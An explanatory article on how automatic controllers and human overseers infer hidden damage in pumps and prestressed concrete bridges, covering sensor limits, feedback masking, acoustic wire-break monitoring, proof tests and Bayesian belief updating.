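# Human oversight of automatic controllers that must infer hidden damage

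## Why controllers have to infer damage, and who oversees them

Automatic systems control or monitor many pipelines, bridges, reactors, railways and power networks. Their sensors record pressure, vibration, strain, temperature and sound. The most important damage is often where no sensor can reach, inside a casing or within concrete. *Hidden damage* means a physical loss of strength, tightness or function that no installed sensor measures directly. Engineers have to infer it from the readings, or write software to do so, and people then have to decide whether to carry on, slow down, inspect or stop.

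For structures, this kind of inference is called structural health monitoring. Farrar, Dervilis and Worden (2025), in *The Past, Present and Future of Structural Health Monitoring*, distinguish it from older inspection methods, which require taking a structure out of service and deciding in advance where to look. Condition monitoring, an older related field, deals mostly with rotating machines such as pumps and has a literature going back to the 1920s.

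The *controller* is the automatic system that reads the sensors and changes how the plant or structure runs. The *operator* is the person on duty who supervises the controller and can overrule it.

### A pump that nobody can look inside

In a hypothetical power station, a pump sends cooling water through a heat exchanger. The pump's impeller turns inside a casing, with a narrow gap between them. Sand in the water slowly widens the gap, and a growing share of the water leaks back through it from the outlet side to the inlet side without leaving the pump. To measure the gap, someone has to stop the pump and open it.

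The pump is in one of three states:

- *Sound*: the gap is close to its width when new.
- *Worn*: the pump still delivers the required flow, but only at a higher speed, and repair can wait for the next planned shutdown.
- *Near failure*: the pump may stop delivering before that shutdown.

Sensors measure flow, speed, outlet pressure, motor current, vibration and bearing temperature. None of them measures the gap.

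The controller uses *feedback control* to hold the flow steady. It repeatedly compares the measured flow with a set value and changes the speed to reduce the difference. Engineers use this method widely because it works even when the cause of a drop in flow is unknown. It also causes *masking*, in which the controller's corrections keep the measured output normal while damage grows.

A *protection system* is separate, simpler equipment that stops or isolates the plant when a reading crosses a fixed limit. On the pump, it might cut the motor when the bearing reaches a certain temperature. It does not estimate wear, and it may act only after the wear has caused heat or shaking. *Derating* is a milder measure than stopping, and means running equipment at reduced load or speed to slow the damage or lower the risk of failure.

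### From load to action

Five links connect the sand in the water to a decision about the pump, and each of them loses information.

| Link | In the pump | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Load to damage | Sand and running hours widen the gap | Nobody recorded how much sand went through |
| Damage to symptom | The pump needs more speed for the same flow | A partly blocked inlet strainer also calls for more speed |
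| Symptom to reading | Instruments record speed, flow and pressure | Noise, drift and changes in demand move the same readings |
| Reading to estimate | Software compares the pump with its performance when new | The description of the new pump may be wrong |
| Estimate to action | A warning reaches the operator | Several possibilities shrink to one number or one light |

Research on bridges and offshore structures documents the same losses. Farrar and colleagues point out that initial flaws and locked-in stresses often determine where damage starts, and that engineers have trouble modeling them. Designers also work with worst-case loads or an envelope of likely ones, which is enough for design but differs from the loads a particular bridge has carried.

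A fatigue crack makes a part more flexible and lowers the frequencies at which the structure naturally vibrates. But the crack disturbs the strain only nearby, and the vibration of the whole structure hardly changes until the damage is severe enough to reroute the load. Different damage can also affect vibration in similar ways. Schneider (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian diagnosis and prognosis of structural deterioration from measured structural responses*, simulated vibration monitoring of an offshore steel frame with fatigue in its welded joints. Successive measurements narrowed the range of plausible damage histories, but histories that produced similar vibration remained hard to tell apart.

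Sensors measure the symptoms of damage at only a few points, and the weather can change the readings. In one highway-bridge test that Farrar and colleagues describe, engineers had 26 accelerometers to inform a computer model with around 10,000 independent movements. On another bridge, which was undamaged and ran north to south, engineers measured the basic bending shape at 10:00 a.m. and again at 5:30 p.m. The two shapes differed because the sun had warmed first one side and then the other. Someone who didn't know about the sun's effect could have mistaken the difference for damage.

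Schneider writes the path from damage to reading as one formula:

$$z_k = h_B\big(h_D(t_k;\theta_D),\,u_k;\,\theta_B\big) + \varepsilon_k$$

Here *z* is the reading at monitoring stage *k*. The inner function, *h_D*, gives the damage at time *t* and depends on uncertain quantities *θ_D*, such as the rate of crack growth. The outer function, *h_B*, converts that damage and the known load *u* into a response that sensors can detect, and depends on its own uncertain quantities, *θ_B*. The last term, *ε*, is the remaining difference between prediction and measurement. Inference works backwards through the formula, from the reading to the damage. Assessing how safe the structure is requires a further model that links damage to failure.

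For simplicity, Schneider's error term combines measurement noise with *model error*, the part of the uncertainty that comes from the estimator's assumptions being wrong. The term deserves some suspicion because averaging many readings reduces random noise but doesn't correct a wrong description of the pump.

In *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk*, Li, Beck and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual practice of warning when a reading passes a fixed safety limit. Such a limit ignores both the changing uncertainty and the consequences of a wrong decision, which they think leads to late alarms. Their method updates its estimate with each new batch of data and weighs the consequences of issuing a warning against those of not issuing one. They tested it on two bridge cases, the fracture of a steel truss member and the rupture of a stay cable.

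### Sensors do not measure damage

*The Fundamental Axioms of Structural Health Monitoring* (2007) set out what Worden, Farrar, Manson and Park considered the settled principles of the field. UC San Diego, which has a research group in the subject, lists them on its website. One begins, "Sensors cannot measure damage." Under this axiom, signal processing has to extract a *feature*, a quantity that responds to damage, and statistical classification has to turn the feature into a statement about damage. For the pump, a feature could be the speed it needs to deliver a given flow at a given pressure.

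Dixit, in *Discussion about the Axioms of Structural Health Monitoring*, agrees with the opening sentence, that sensors do not measure damage, but finds it empty because a sensor by definition measures a response. The 2007 paper itself calls the fact unsurprising. Dixit also denies that every method needs statistical classification. The objection is logically fair, but the truism still has some use in a control room, because a screen that shows "wear: 40%" beside "flow: 300 litres per second" displays an inference and a measurement in the same way.

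Dixit objects more strongly to another of the axioms, that any assessment of damage requires a comparison between two states of the system. Railway tappers strike a rail with a hammer and judge it by the sound, without having heard that rail when it was new. They rely on experience, which Dixit refuses to call a baseline. For the pump, the disagreement matters less than it sounds, because the estimate is only as good as the reference the analyst uses, whether that is a test of this pump when new or general knowledge of such pumps.

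Dixit criticises the 2007 version but largely agrees with it that a measurement more sensitive to damage is also more sensitive to changes in operation and surroundings. The 2007 version adds that clever feature extraction can break this link, a qualification Dixit drops.

### Four questions, each harder than the last

Schneider names four tasks: detection (whether there is damage), localization (where it is), quantification (how much there is) and prognosis (how long until failure). A change in a feature may be enough for detection. Localization and quantification generally require a model that relates the structure's condition to its behaviour. Prognosis also requires a model of how the damage grows.

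Other schemes divide the ladder differently. *A Pole-Based Approach to Interpret Electromechanical Impedance Measurements in Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) credits Rytter with five stages and illustrates how far apart the first ones are. It examines a technique used to assess a structure's condition from electrical measurements on attached sensors. In the tests it describes, all three sensors detected added mass, added stiffness and actual damage, but the resulting damage scores did not show which of these had occurred.

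Lack of data is the main obstacle to going beyond detecting damage. Detecting a departure from normal requires only records of the healthy structure. Harder questions require labelled records of damaged structures, which hardly exist for expensive structures because owners repair or retire them and won't deliberately damage an aircraft in several ways to train an algorithm. Sources disagree about whether locating damage requires such records. The 2007 axioms include location among the things that healthy data can reveal, while the 2025 review, which shares two authors with them, gives location as an example of a task that needs damage data.

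For the pump, the first question is whether anything has changed. The second is whether the change is in the impeller gap, a bearing or a seal. The third is whether the part is merely worn or close to failure. The fourth is its *remaining useful life*, the estimated time or use left before a component can no longer do its job. That depends partly on how hard the plant runs the pump from now on, so it would be uncertain even if the gap were measured perfectly.

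### Beliefs and alarms

Because the readings fit more than one damage state, the controller assigns a probability to each possible state, given all readings so far. This set of probabilities is called a *belief*. For the pump, it might be 90% sound, 8% worn and 2% near failure. The controller updates the belief with each new reading.

Probabilities are *calibrated* when they match how often the event occurs. The belief above gives a 10% chance of some kind of damage. If that figure is calibrated, maintenance staff who opened a hundred pumps with the same probability should find about ten damaged.

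An alarm turns the belief into a yes or a no. A *false alarm* is a warning without damage, and a *miss* is damage without a warning. With the same sensors and estimator, a lower alarm threshold generally means fewer misses but more false alarms. Farrar and colleagues list where to set the threshold among the field's unsolved problems and suggest basing the choice on risk and cost.

Sometimes it is better to gather more information before acting. *A decision framework for selecting information-transfer strategies in population-based SHM* (2023) treats inspection as a separate decision, with its own cost, that people make before deciding on maintenance. The *value of information* is how much an inspection or a new reading lowers the expected cost of the decision, before subtracting the cost of the inspection or reading itself.

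Many of these estimates now come from a *digital twin*, a computer model of one particular asset that is kept up to date with its sensor data. Definitions of the term vary. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for models that also send information back to the plant, and calls a model that only receives data a "digital shadow". The paper also quotes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's definition, which requires a virtual representation synchronised closely enough with the asset to match its current state. Inferring damage depends on the flow of data into the model, while the return path matters once the model's output can change how the plant runs.

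### The people around the pump

In the invented power station, four people share oversight of the pump's controller. The control-room operator watches many systems at once and can slow or stop the pump within written limits. The data analyst maintains the estimator, checks the sensors for drift and compares months of readings, mostly in office hours. The maintenance engineer can have the pump opened, and her inspection provides the only direct evidence of wear. The manager who can authorise a shutdown is responsible for lost production as well as safety, and has probably not looked at any of the raw readings.

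Information also gets lost between these people. The analyst may doubt one of the pressure sensors, yet the manager may hear only "8% worn". At night the operator may have to interpret an alarm without the others there. The 2010 oil pipeline rupture near Marshall, Michigan, made this difficulty notorious.

### How far practice had gone by 2025 and 2026

Damage monitoring is most mature for rotating machinery, which has an extensive set of standards, according to Farrar and colleagues, while almost every sensing system for anything else is a one-off design. They describe structural health monitoring as arguably "on the cusp of widespread industrial uptake", but note that owners want to see a system proven on a real structure before they buy it and will not let anyone damage a real structure to prove it. Nuclear digital twins are at an earlier stage. Theos and colleagues report that most remain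 conceptual or confined to non-nuclear tests. Their own twin, of a small research reactor at Purdue University, can recommend actions, though their demonstration over a full operating cycle covered estimation and short-term forecasting.

Two bridges at Bad Schandau, in the German state of Saxony, are an example of monitoring that advises. After the Carola Bridge in Dresden collapsed in September 2024, inspectors checked comparable bridges across the state. They found cracks in Bad Schandau's bridge over the Elbe, near the prestressing steel, which is tensioned to hold the concrete in compression, and the authorities closed the bridge on 7 November, according to Medienservice Sachsen, the state's press service. Steel samples showed signs of stress corrosion under the microscope but little outward damage. The bridge reopened on 10 April 2025 after a load test, as the state's infrastructure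 ministry announced in *Freie Fahrt* (2025).

Traffic has been restricted on the neighbouring bridge over the railway since October 2025. Medienservice Sachsen reports that acoustic sensors there detect the breaking of prestressing steel and trigger an automatic alarm. This comes close to measuring damage directly, but the sensors cannot count breaks that happened before they were installed. The system only issues a warning. On the Elbe bridge, people decided to close the bridge after an inspection and to reopen it after a test.

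In California, the San Diego utility SDG&E uses a system that automatically cuts power to broken lines. The live end of a snapped line can start a wildfire when it lands, which SDG&E estimates takes 1.37 seconds on average. The utility's equipment takes synchronised voltage measurements along the line. When they indicate a break, a controller cuts the power to that section within a few hundred milliseconds, according to T&D World's *Cutting Power Before a Broken Line Touches Ground*. PAC World's *Centralized Protection Protection* reports that the wire has dropped about a metre by then, which is consistent with free fall, since falling one metre takes roughly 0.45 seconds. The utility began trials in 2015. T&D World reports successful field tests on ten circuits and a plan to cover the high-fire-threat district by 2026, and PAC World reports 150 deployments in progress.

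In the terms used for the pump, this is closer to a protection system than to a controller that manages slow wear. The wire is either whole or broken, cutting the power is a safe response to a break, and no operator could react in time. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It accepts full automation for tasks such as stopping a cascade of electrical failures, where people are physically too slow, if the design has safeguards. It assigns predictive maintenance, which includes the pump, to automatic systems under a human supervisor who can take over.

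## Finding out which damage the sensors can reveal

Estimation software will produce a figure for the pump's wear even if the readings contain no information about it. Before anyone relies on that figure, the analyst and the maintenance engineer can check it on paper by listing the ways the pump can deteriorate, working out how each would affect each sensor, and comparing the results. No software can find damage that changes none of the readings. If two kinds of damage change the readings in the same way, software can detect that something is wrong but can't tell which kind it is.

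Suppose a bypass pipe runs from the pump's outlet back to its inlet, with a valve that should stay shut in normal operation. The controller's flow meter is downstream, at the heat exchanger. A wide impeller gap and a leaking bypass valve both let water flow back to the pump's inlet, and the controller compensates for either by running the pump faster.

| Damage | Speed needed for the set flow | Outlet pressure | Motor current | Vibration and bearing temperature | Added flow meter at the pump's outlet |
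|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide impeller gap | Higher | Same | Higher | Same | Agrees with the meter at the heat exchanger |
| Leaking bypass valve | Higher | Same | Higher | Same | Reads more than the meter at the heat exchanger |
| Worn bearing | Same | Same | Slightly higher | Higher | Agrees |
| Casing thinned by corrosion | Same | Same | Same | Same | Agrees |

With the original sensors, the wide gap and the leaking valve produce the same readings. A second flow meter, between the pump and the start of the bypass, can distinguish them because water that escapes through the valve passes this meter first, while water that slips back across the gap never reaches it. The new meter cannot reveal the thinned casing, which leaves the readings normal until it leaks or bursts. Finding that damage requires another kind of instrument, such as an ultrasonic thickness gauge held against the wall.

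In practice the entries have to be numbers, because a difference smaller than the sensors' errors can't reveal the damage. If the valve leaks 3 litres per second out of 300 and each meter is accurate to 1%, the difference between their readings could be due to measurement error alone.

Engineers have two terms for what the check establishes. Damage is *observable* if someone with a correct description of the plant and its loads could work out the present damage from a run of readings. A constant in that description, such as a wear rate, is *identifiable* if only one value of it fits the readings. In the notation of Schneider's formula, two sets of constants are indistinguishable when they predict the same reading at every stage *k*:

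$$h_B\big(h_D(t_k;\theta_D),u_k;\theta_B\big)=h_B\big(h_D(t_k;\theta'_D),u_k;\theta'_B\big)$$

No estimator can then distinguish between them from the data, not even a filter that updates its estimate with each reading. If the estimate favors one, that is because of the analyst's starting assumptions.

Damage can be observable while its causes are not identifiable. Suppose the pump loses 2% of its original capacity a month. The cause could be either one tonne of sand a month that removes 2% per tonne or four tonnes that remove 0.5% each. The analyst can track the wear without knowing which is true, but the difference matters when deciding whether to buy a screen that keeps out one tonne a month. The screen would stop the wear if one tonne is coming through, but reduce it by only a quarter if four tonnes are.

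The formula also contains the load, *u*. Two explanations that predict the same sensor readings under today's load may predict different readings under another, so tests that deliberately change the load can reveal damage that normal running does not.

### Weather and load

The classic measurements of how much weather affects sensor readings come from the Z24 bridge in Switzerland, which researchers monitored for about nine months and then deliberately damaged. The bridge's first four natural frequencies varied by 14% to 18% before the damage. Temperature can change such frequencies about as much as damage does.

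*Modal Identification and Damage Detection on a Concrete Highway Bridge* (2002) describes a bridge that was damaged in fifteen stages and measured on the night after each one. A team recorded the bridge's response to a shaker and its ordinary vibration, which came mainly from air pressure waves as traffic passed underneath. Each record of ordinary vibration lasted about eleven minutes, short enough for the temperature to stay nearly constant. The temperature could still differ between nights, so records from different nights were not necessarily comparable.

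Peeters (2001) accounted for temperature by modelling the healthy bridge from data recorded before the damage. The models predict each frequency from the temperature and give a range around the prediction. A frequency outside the range probably has a cause other than temperature. The approach detected the staged damage on Z24.

Suppose a bridge vibrates at 4.3 hertz in winter and 3.7 in summer. If damage lowers the frequency to 4.1 hertz on a January day, an alarm set to go off below 3.7 hertz would miss it. Comparing the reading with a model's prediction for that day, 4.25 to 4.35 hertz, would reveal the drop at once.

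The method needs a long record of the undamaged bridge across the full range of weather. If the bridge was already damaged when recording began, or if damage grows slowly during the reference year, the model includes that damage in its normal range. A reading outside that range rules out only the temperature effects in the model. Heavier traffic or a loose sensor could still have caused it.

Another approach is to measure something that temperature hardly affects. *Investigating the influence of damage and frost on the strain mode shapes* (2023) reports a year of monitoring on a steel railway bridge with eighty fibre-optic strain sensors. Most of the natural frequencies shifted with temperature, especially in frost. The strain mode shapes, which are the patterns of stretching and squeezing along the bridge as it vibrates, mostly stayed the same. This approach requires a dense grid of sensors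 because the strain must be measured at many points to capture each pattern.

Even an undamaged pump has to run faster when the plant needs more water or the river level at the inlet drops. The analyst therefore has to compare speeds at the same flow and water level, or correct for differences in both.

### Masking

The pump's controller adds a difficulty that an ordinary bridge does not have, because it acts on the readings. When new, the pump delivers the required flow at 80% of full speed. Sand then takes away 2 percentage points of its original full-speed capacity each month. Assume for simplicity that flow is proportional to speed. After *n* months, the speed command is

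$$\text{speed}=\frac{80}{100-2n}\times 100\%$$

until it reaches the maximum.

| Month | Capacity at full speed (% of new) | Speed command (%) | Flow (% of set value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80.0 | 100 |
| 1 | 98 | 81.6 | 100 |
| 5 | 90 | 88.9 | 100 |
| 9 | 82 | 97.6 | 100 |
| 10 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 11 | 78 | 100 | 97.5 |
| 12 | 76 | 100 | 95 |

To an operator who watches only the flow, the pump looks healthy for ten months and then suddenly declines. But the impeller has been wearing steadily from the start, and the speed command showed the wear in the first month.

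So feedback preserves the information but moves it from the controlled quantity to the controller's command, which the system should record and display. The display should also show the remaining margin. In month nine the flow is still on target, but the pump has less than 3 points of speed left for a hot day or a blocked strainer.

The speed command rises by 1.6 points in the first month and by 2.4 in the tenth, although wear continues at a constant rate. A straight line through the first month's rise would predict that the speed would reach its limit a little after month twelve, more than two months late. Converting speed back into lost capacity removes that error.

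Steady control also limits what the analyst can learn. When a controller keeps the flow constant, the sensors take readings at nearly the same operating point every day. Two faults that would behave differently at low and high flow may then look alike for months. Changing the set flow for an hour, if the plant can tolerate it, may help tell them apart.

In *Health aware control of feedback systems with application to predictive maintenance*, Gong, Huynh and colleagues (2024) study a control loop whose physical structure is unknown and in which random hidden damage builds up in the actuator, the part that carries out the controller's commands. They predict the remaining useful life of the whole loop and use the prediction to adjust the controller's settings.

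### When the sensor is at fault

The speed command reveals wear only if the flow meter is accurate. Suppose the meter drifts until, after five months, it reads 11% too high, and the pump has lost 10% of its capacity. The meter still shows the set flow of 300 litres per second, so the controller does not change the speed. The true flow is 270 litres per second, which the worn pump delivers at its original 80% speed. Flow and speed both look normal because the meter's error almost exactly offsets the lost capacity.

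A meter that instead drifts low causes a false alarm, because the controller speeds up a healthy pump and the rising speed looks like wear.

Physical balances can expose such faults, because readings from different instruments have to obey the same laws. One balance for the pump uses heat. The heat that the cooling water carries away equals its mass flow times its heat capacity times its rise in temperature:

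$$P=\dot m\,c\,\Delta T$$

Suppose the heat exchanger has to remove 10 megawatts. The water warms by 8.0 °C at a true flow of 300 kilograms per second, and by 8.8 °C at 270. If the true flow is 270 but the sensor reads 300, an analyst who calculates the heat removed from that reading and the 8.8 °C rise gets 11.1 megawatts, while instruments on the hot side measure only 10. This mismatch doesn't depend on pump wear, so it can be detected however worn the pump is.

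A failed heat balance does not identify the faulty instrument, but the extra flow meter helps again. If it reads 270 at the pump's outlet while the meter at the heat exchanger reads 300, water would have to be entering the pipe between them, where it has no source. A leaking bypass valve would produce the opposite difference. Together with the failed heat balance, the flow readings point to the meter at the heat exchanger. If the two flow meters agree and the heat balance still fails, a thermometer may be at fault, or both flow meters may have drifted together, as meters of the same make and age can.

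Balances hold only when conditions are steady, because the metal and the water in the pipes store heat. Every instrument also adds error, so a small drift can go unnoticed for a long time.

Falsified readings are harder, since someone may have chosen them to look plausible. *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File* (2026), an opinion article in Eurasia Review, describes a joint US advisory from April 2026. According to the article, Iranian-affiliated attackers interfered with industrial controllers reachable from the internet and altered what operators saw on their screens. The advisory reported disruption and financial losses but no catastrophic physical failure.

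An intruder who changes only the flow reading will stop the heat balance from adding up, but one who knows the balances and can change every reading can supply a consistent set of false values. The cross-check then needs at least one instrument that the intruder cannot alter, such as a dial gauge on the pipe that someone reads in person.

### Damage older than the sensors

In prestressed concrete bridges, even perfect sensors cannot solve the problem of hidden steel damage if they are installed too late. Builders run the prestressing steel through ducts in the concrete as wires or strands, tension it and fill the ducts with mortar. *Gläserne Brücken* (Drießen, 2026) describes how delays on the building site may leave water or air in a duct, where the steel corrodes, cracks under its constant tension and breaks piece by piece, with no sign on the outside.

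Hydrogen-induced stress corrosion cracking brought down part of the Carola Bridge in Dresden on 11 September 2024, a few minutes after a tram crossed. TU Dresden's *Expert report on the collapse of the Carola Bridge* (2024) summarises the findings of Steffen Marx, whom the city commissioned to investigate. The corrosion began during construction and continued for decades inside the bridge, largely independently of surface damage, while traffic fatigued the steel. The trade site Bridgeweb reports that about 68% of the tendons (bundles of prestressing steel) were damaged to the point of failure.

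Weather probably affected the timing of the collapse. Leuze Verlag's *Corrosion of the Carola Bridge* describes two unusually hot weeks and then a sharp drop in air temperature on the last night. The top of the bridge shortened while the river kept warming it from below, and the resulting stress, combined with traffic, probably broke the decisive wires. Temperature is therefore a load on the bridge as well as a disturbance to subtract from the readings.

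Schacht, Marx and colleagues (2025) write in *Einsturz der Carolabrücke in Dresden Teil 2* that the collapse came without prior notice. Mark Alexander Ahrens, a concrete engineer at Ruhr University Bochum whom Drießen interviewed, says that no bridge collapses without warning and that there are always symptoms. Both can be right, because a breaking wire makes a sound but nobody had put up sensors to record it. The city had inspected the bridge to the usual standards, and the investigation concluded that those methods could not reliably have predicted the collapse, according to Bridgeweb (2024).

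For this case, German engineers use a version of the paper check in which the inspector's eyes are the sensor. They calculate whether tendon breaks would crack the concrete visibly before the bridge fails. Paul, Sanio and Mark note in *Detektion innerer Spannstahlbrüche durch faseroptische Messungen an Betonoberflächen* that a bridge often cannot pass this check, especially near its supports. When a bridge does not pass, visual inspection is not enough, however careful and frequent it is.

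Acoustic monitoring can reveal some hidden damage by picking up the sound of a prestressing wire breaking. Pirskawetz, Zaripova and colleagues (2025) explain why this works in *Simulation der Schallemissionen von Spanndrahtbrüchen*. A typical wire has a cross-section of 20 to 40 square millimetres and a tension of around 1,000 newtons per square millimetre, so the force in it is about the weight of two to four tonnes. When the wire snaps, it releases a lot of energy, and sensors can reliably detect the sound from 10 to 15 metres away.

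Sensor spacing determines what the system will miss. Before installing the sensors, engineers strike the concrete with a spring-loaded test hammer and measure how quickly the sound fades with distance. Käding and Marx (2024), in *Acoustic Emission Monitoring in Prestressed Concrete*, compared hammer blows with 1,092 wire breaks in girders from three bridges. The sound of the hammer blows generally faded more slowly. Uncorrected hammer measurements would therefore lead engineers to place the sensors too far apart, so they recommend multiplying the measured fading by 1.2 and allowing for scatter. Where no measurement is possible, they suggest assuming a loss of at least 6 decibels per metre along the bridge, which halves the amplitude with every metre.

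The limitation noted at Bad Schandau, that the sensors miss earlier breaks, remains even with ideal spacing. Pirskawetz (2023), in *Richtlinie „Detektion von Spanndrahtbrüchen mit Schallemission“*, presents a German guideline for the method, which appeared in 2024 as the first of its kind. It also confines the count to breaks within range of the sensors. The number of intact wires is therefore

$$N_{\text{intact}}=N_{\text{total}}-N_{\text{before}}-N_{\text{counted}}-N_{\text{missed}}$$

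and the sensors supply only one of the three numbers to subtract. A bridge with 1,000 wires and 20 counted breaks might have 980 left or 600.

The unknown earlier breaks also make it harder to judge how dangerous a new one is. *Bauwerksuntersuchungen an Betonbrücken mit spannungsrisskorrosionsgefährdetem Spannstahl* (2025), by the engineering firm KHP, explains that a broken wire puts more stress on its neighbours, which can start a chain reaction. The same 20 breaks are therefore more dangerous if many others came before them.

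Paul and colleagues list two methods in use besides acoustic measurement for this kind of damage. One detects disturbances in the magnetic field around magnetised steel. It can find old breaks, but engineers need access to the individual tendons. TU Dresden's summary therefore goes too far in calling acoustic measurement the only way to detect and assess such damage. Pirskawetz's narrower claim, that acoustic monitoring is the only method that detects individual breaks both reliably and at a reasonable cost, is easier to defend.

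Engineers can also drill into a bridge and inspect its tendons directly. A routine inspection of Berlin's Rudolf-Wissell-Brücke, a motorway bridge, found a broken tendon in early October 2026. Berliner Zeitung's *Riss unter der A100* (2026) reports that specialists then began drilling into the casing of 21 other tendons at around 700 points. Halfway through, they had found damaged casing but nothing that reduced the bridge's strength. The bridge does not contain the steel prone to stress corrosion, so a check limited to bridges with that steel would have excluded it.

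Several German bridges have nonetheless stayed in use under acoustic monitoring. Käding and Marx describe systems in Hagen (installed in 2018), Leer (2020), Walldorf (2021), Dortmund (2022) and Wismar (2023). In Berlin, one half of the Elsenbrücke carried traffic until its demolition. According to DGZfP (2022), the German society for non-destructive testing, acoustic sensors there worked alongside laser measurements of sagging, and an inspector examined the bridge and tapped the concrete with a hammer every two weeks. Each method can miss damage that the others detect, so combining them is better than adding more microphones.

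After part of the bridge in Dresden collapsed, the authorities used acoustic monitoring to let ships pass for a time beneath the sections still standing, although engineers could not show by calculation that these met the required safety level. The authorities closed the river again when another piece of prestressing steel broke, as The Maritime Executive's *Slowly Collapsing Bridge Disrupts River Navigation in Dresden* reports.

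A lack of signals is harder to interpret than a signal that a wire has broken. *Schallemissionsmonitoring an einer Spannbetonbrücke in Deutschland* describes a bridge whose monitoring system had run since 2018 without any sign of a broken wire. Perhaps no wire had broken, but a sensor that had come loose from the concrete would produce the same record. The guideline therefore requires function checks in which someone creates a reference signal on the bridge. The system has to detect the signal, locate it to the specified accuracy and set off the full chain of alarms.

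### Tests that expose hidden faults

The reference signal is an example of a *proof test*, a deliberate action that reveals a hidden fault. Such tests matter most for equipment that normally does nothing. Suppose the power station has a standby valve that should open an emergency water supply if the pump fails. If the valve has rusted shut, it gives the same readings as a good one until somebody tries to move it.

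How often to move it depends on a simple calculation. Let *λ* be the rate of failures that nothing reveals between tests, and *T* the time between tests. If the valve worked at the last test, the probability that it has failed by time *t* is about *λt*. This rises from zero just after a test to *λT* just before the next. A demand for the valve may come at any moment, so the average matters:

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right)dt\;\approx\;\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

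PFD stands for *probability of failure on demand*. If valves of this kind fail unnoticed at a rate of 0.02 a year, or once in fifty valve-years, testing them yearly gives an average PFD of 0.01, which means a valve would fail to open in about one emergency in a hundred. Testing every three months reduces the average to 0.0025, and testing every five years raises it to 0.05.

The approximation works when *λT* is small. For the five-year interval the exact result is 0.048, which is close enough. Its other assumptions cause more trouble:

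- The failure rate is constant. An ageing valve fails more often, and a rate taken from younger valves will be too low.
- The test finds every fault. Moving the valve halfway shows that it is not stuck, but not that it opens fully or passes enough water.
- Testing and repair take no time and do no harm. In reality the valve is unavailable during both, and someone may leave it in the wrong position afterwards.
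- Emergencies are unrelated to the valve's condition. Sand that wears out the pump may also jam the valve.

The faults that a test misses can account for most of the average. Suppose the yearly test finds 80% of the faults, and the other 20% remain until an overhaul every ten years. The average is then 0.8 × 0.02 × 1/2 plus 0.2 × 0.02 × 10/2, or 0.028. That is nearly three times the figure for a perfect yearly test, and more frequent testing of the same kind could not reduce it below 0.02.

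A second standby valve helps less than it would if the two valves failed independently. In that case, the chance of finding both stuck would average *λ²T²*/3, or about 0.00013 with a yearly test. But valves of the same make, in the same water and maintained by the same crew, are likely to share some causes of failure. Even if only one failure in twenty disables both, the shared failures alone contribute 0.05 × 0.02 × 1/2, or 0.0005, about four times the figure for independent failures.

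The operator can also proof-test the cooling pump, even though it runs all the time. Once a month, the operator could run it at full speed for a few minutes and send the surplus water through the bypass. The meter at the pump's outlet would then show its capacity directly, which would be 98% of new after one month and 90% after five. During the test, the controller no longer masks the pump's lost capacity by holding the flow steady. The test requires a reliable flow meter and a plant that can tolerate the disturbance.

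The equivalent for a bridge is a load test. Stadt Bad Schandau's *Belastungstest an der Elbebrücke vom 1. bis 3. April* (2025) announced the test that preceded the reopening of the town's Elbe bridge. A remote-controlled heavy vehicle would cross slowly, with up to 50 tonnes of extra weight added in steps, while instruments recorded how the bridge responded. A load test shows whether the bridge can carry a given load with its remaining wires, even when the number of earlier breaks is unknown.

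The result applies only to the load tested, on the day of the test. Medienservice Sachsen explained beforehand that success would allow traffic only up to the proven level, and that the limit would stay below the original design load to avoid new damage. After the test, acoustic monitoring can count any further breaks, which it does well. Sächsisches Staatsministerium für Infrastruktur und Landesentwicklung's *Elbebrücke Bad Schandau* (2025) said that the bridge would remain safe for at least another year even if more steel broke. In November 2025 the ministry raised the limit from 7.5 to 30 tonnes, with lorries keeping 50 metres apart (*Fahrzeuge bis 30 Tonnen dürfen Elbebrücke in Bad Schandau wieder queren*, 2025). The state still plans to replace the bridge, according to TAG24's *Nach Einsturz der Carolabrücke*.

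Dresden's bridge on Budapester Straße contains the same type of steel as the Carola Bridge and is in worse shape. Monitoring began in spring 2025. In summer 2026, TAG24's *Weitere Spanndrähte an Brücke Budapester Straße gerissen* reported that one row of piers had a reserve of at most 16 further wire breaks, and that more wires had since broken. Any such reserve depends on an assumption about the wires that broke before spring 2025. TAG24's *Reserve aufgebraucht* reported that by August about 100 of the 1,000 wires there had broken within a year and the reserve was gone. Because the sensors had located the damage, engineers could put emergency supports where the bridge needed them. Marx, who advises on the bridge, said that without the acoustic data the city would already have had to demolish it.

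A load test with four heavy vehicles weighing up to 330 tonnes followed, starting on 10 August according to n-tv's *Belastungstest an zentraler Dresdner Brücke begonnen* (2026). The engineers hoped for a few more years of restricted traffic at best, but in the worst case the test would reveal damage that the monitoring had not found, and the bridge would close for good.

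## Estimating the damage from partial data

The software uses each sensor reading to update the probabilities of the possible damage states. Most methods repeat two steps. Before each reading, a damage model adjusts these probabilities for wear since the previous reading. After the reading, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the states in which such a reading is likely and lowers the others.

### Predict and correct

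For the pump, the damage model is a short list of chances. Maintenance has just opened the pump and found it sound, so the belief starts at 100% sound. Records of similar pumps show that, of those sound at the start of a month, 4% are worn and 1% are near failure by the end. After a month, and before any new reading, the belief is therefore 0.95 sound, 0.04 worn and 0.01 near failure. In general,

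$$\tilde b_{k+1}(x')=\sum_{x}p(x'\mid x,u_k)\,b_k(x)$$

Here *b_k*(*x*) is the probability of state *x* after reading *k*. The term *p*(*x′* | *x*, *u_k*) is the chance that a pump in state *x* will be in state *x′* by the next reading, given the load *u_k* in between. The sum runs over all the states the pump may be in now, and the tilde marks a belief that does not yet include the new reading. Li and colleagues use an integral instead of a sum because crack depth varies continuously. They also let the bridge manager's action change the load, since closing a bridge keeps traffic from lengthening the crack.

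Without readings, the belief shifts towards damage. If a fifth of worn pumps come near failure each month, a second month without a reading changes the belief to about 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03.

When a reading arrives, Bayes' rule gives the corrected belief:

$$b_{k+1}(x')=\frac{p(z_{k+1}\mid x')\,\tilde b_{k+1}(x')}{\sum_{x''}p(z_{k+1}\mid x'')\,\tilde b_{k+1}(x'')}$$

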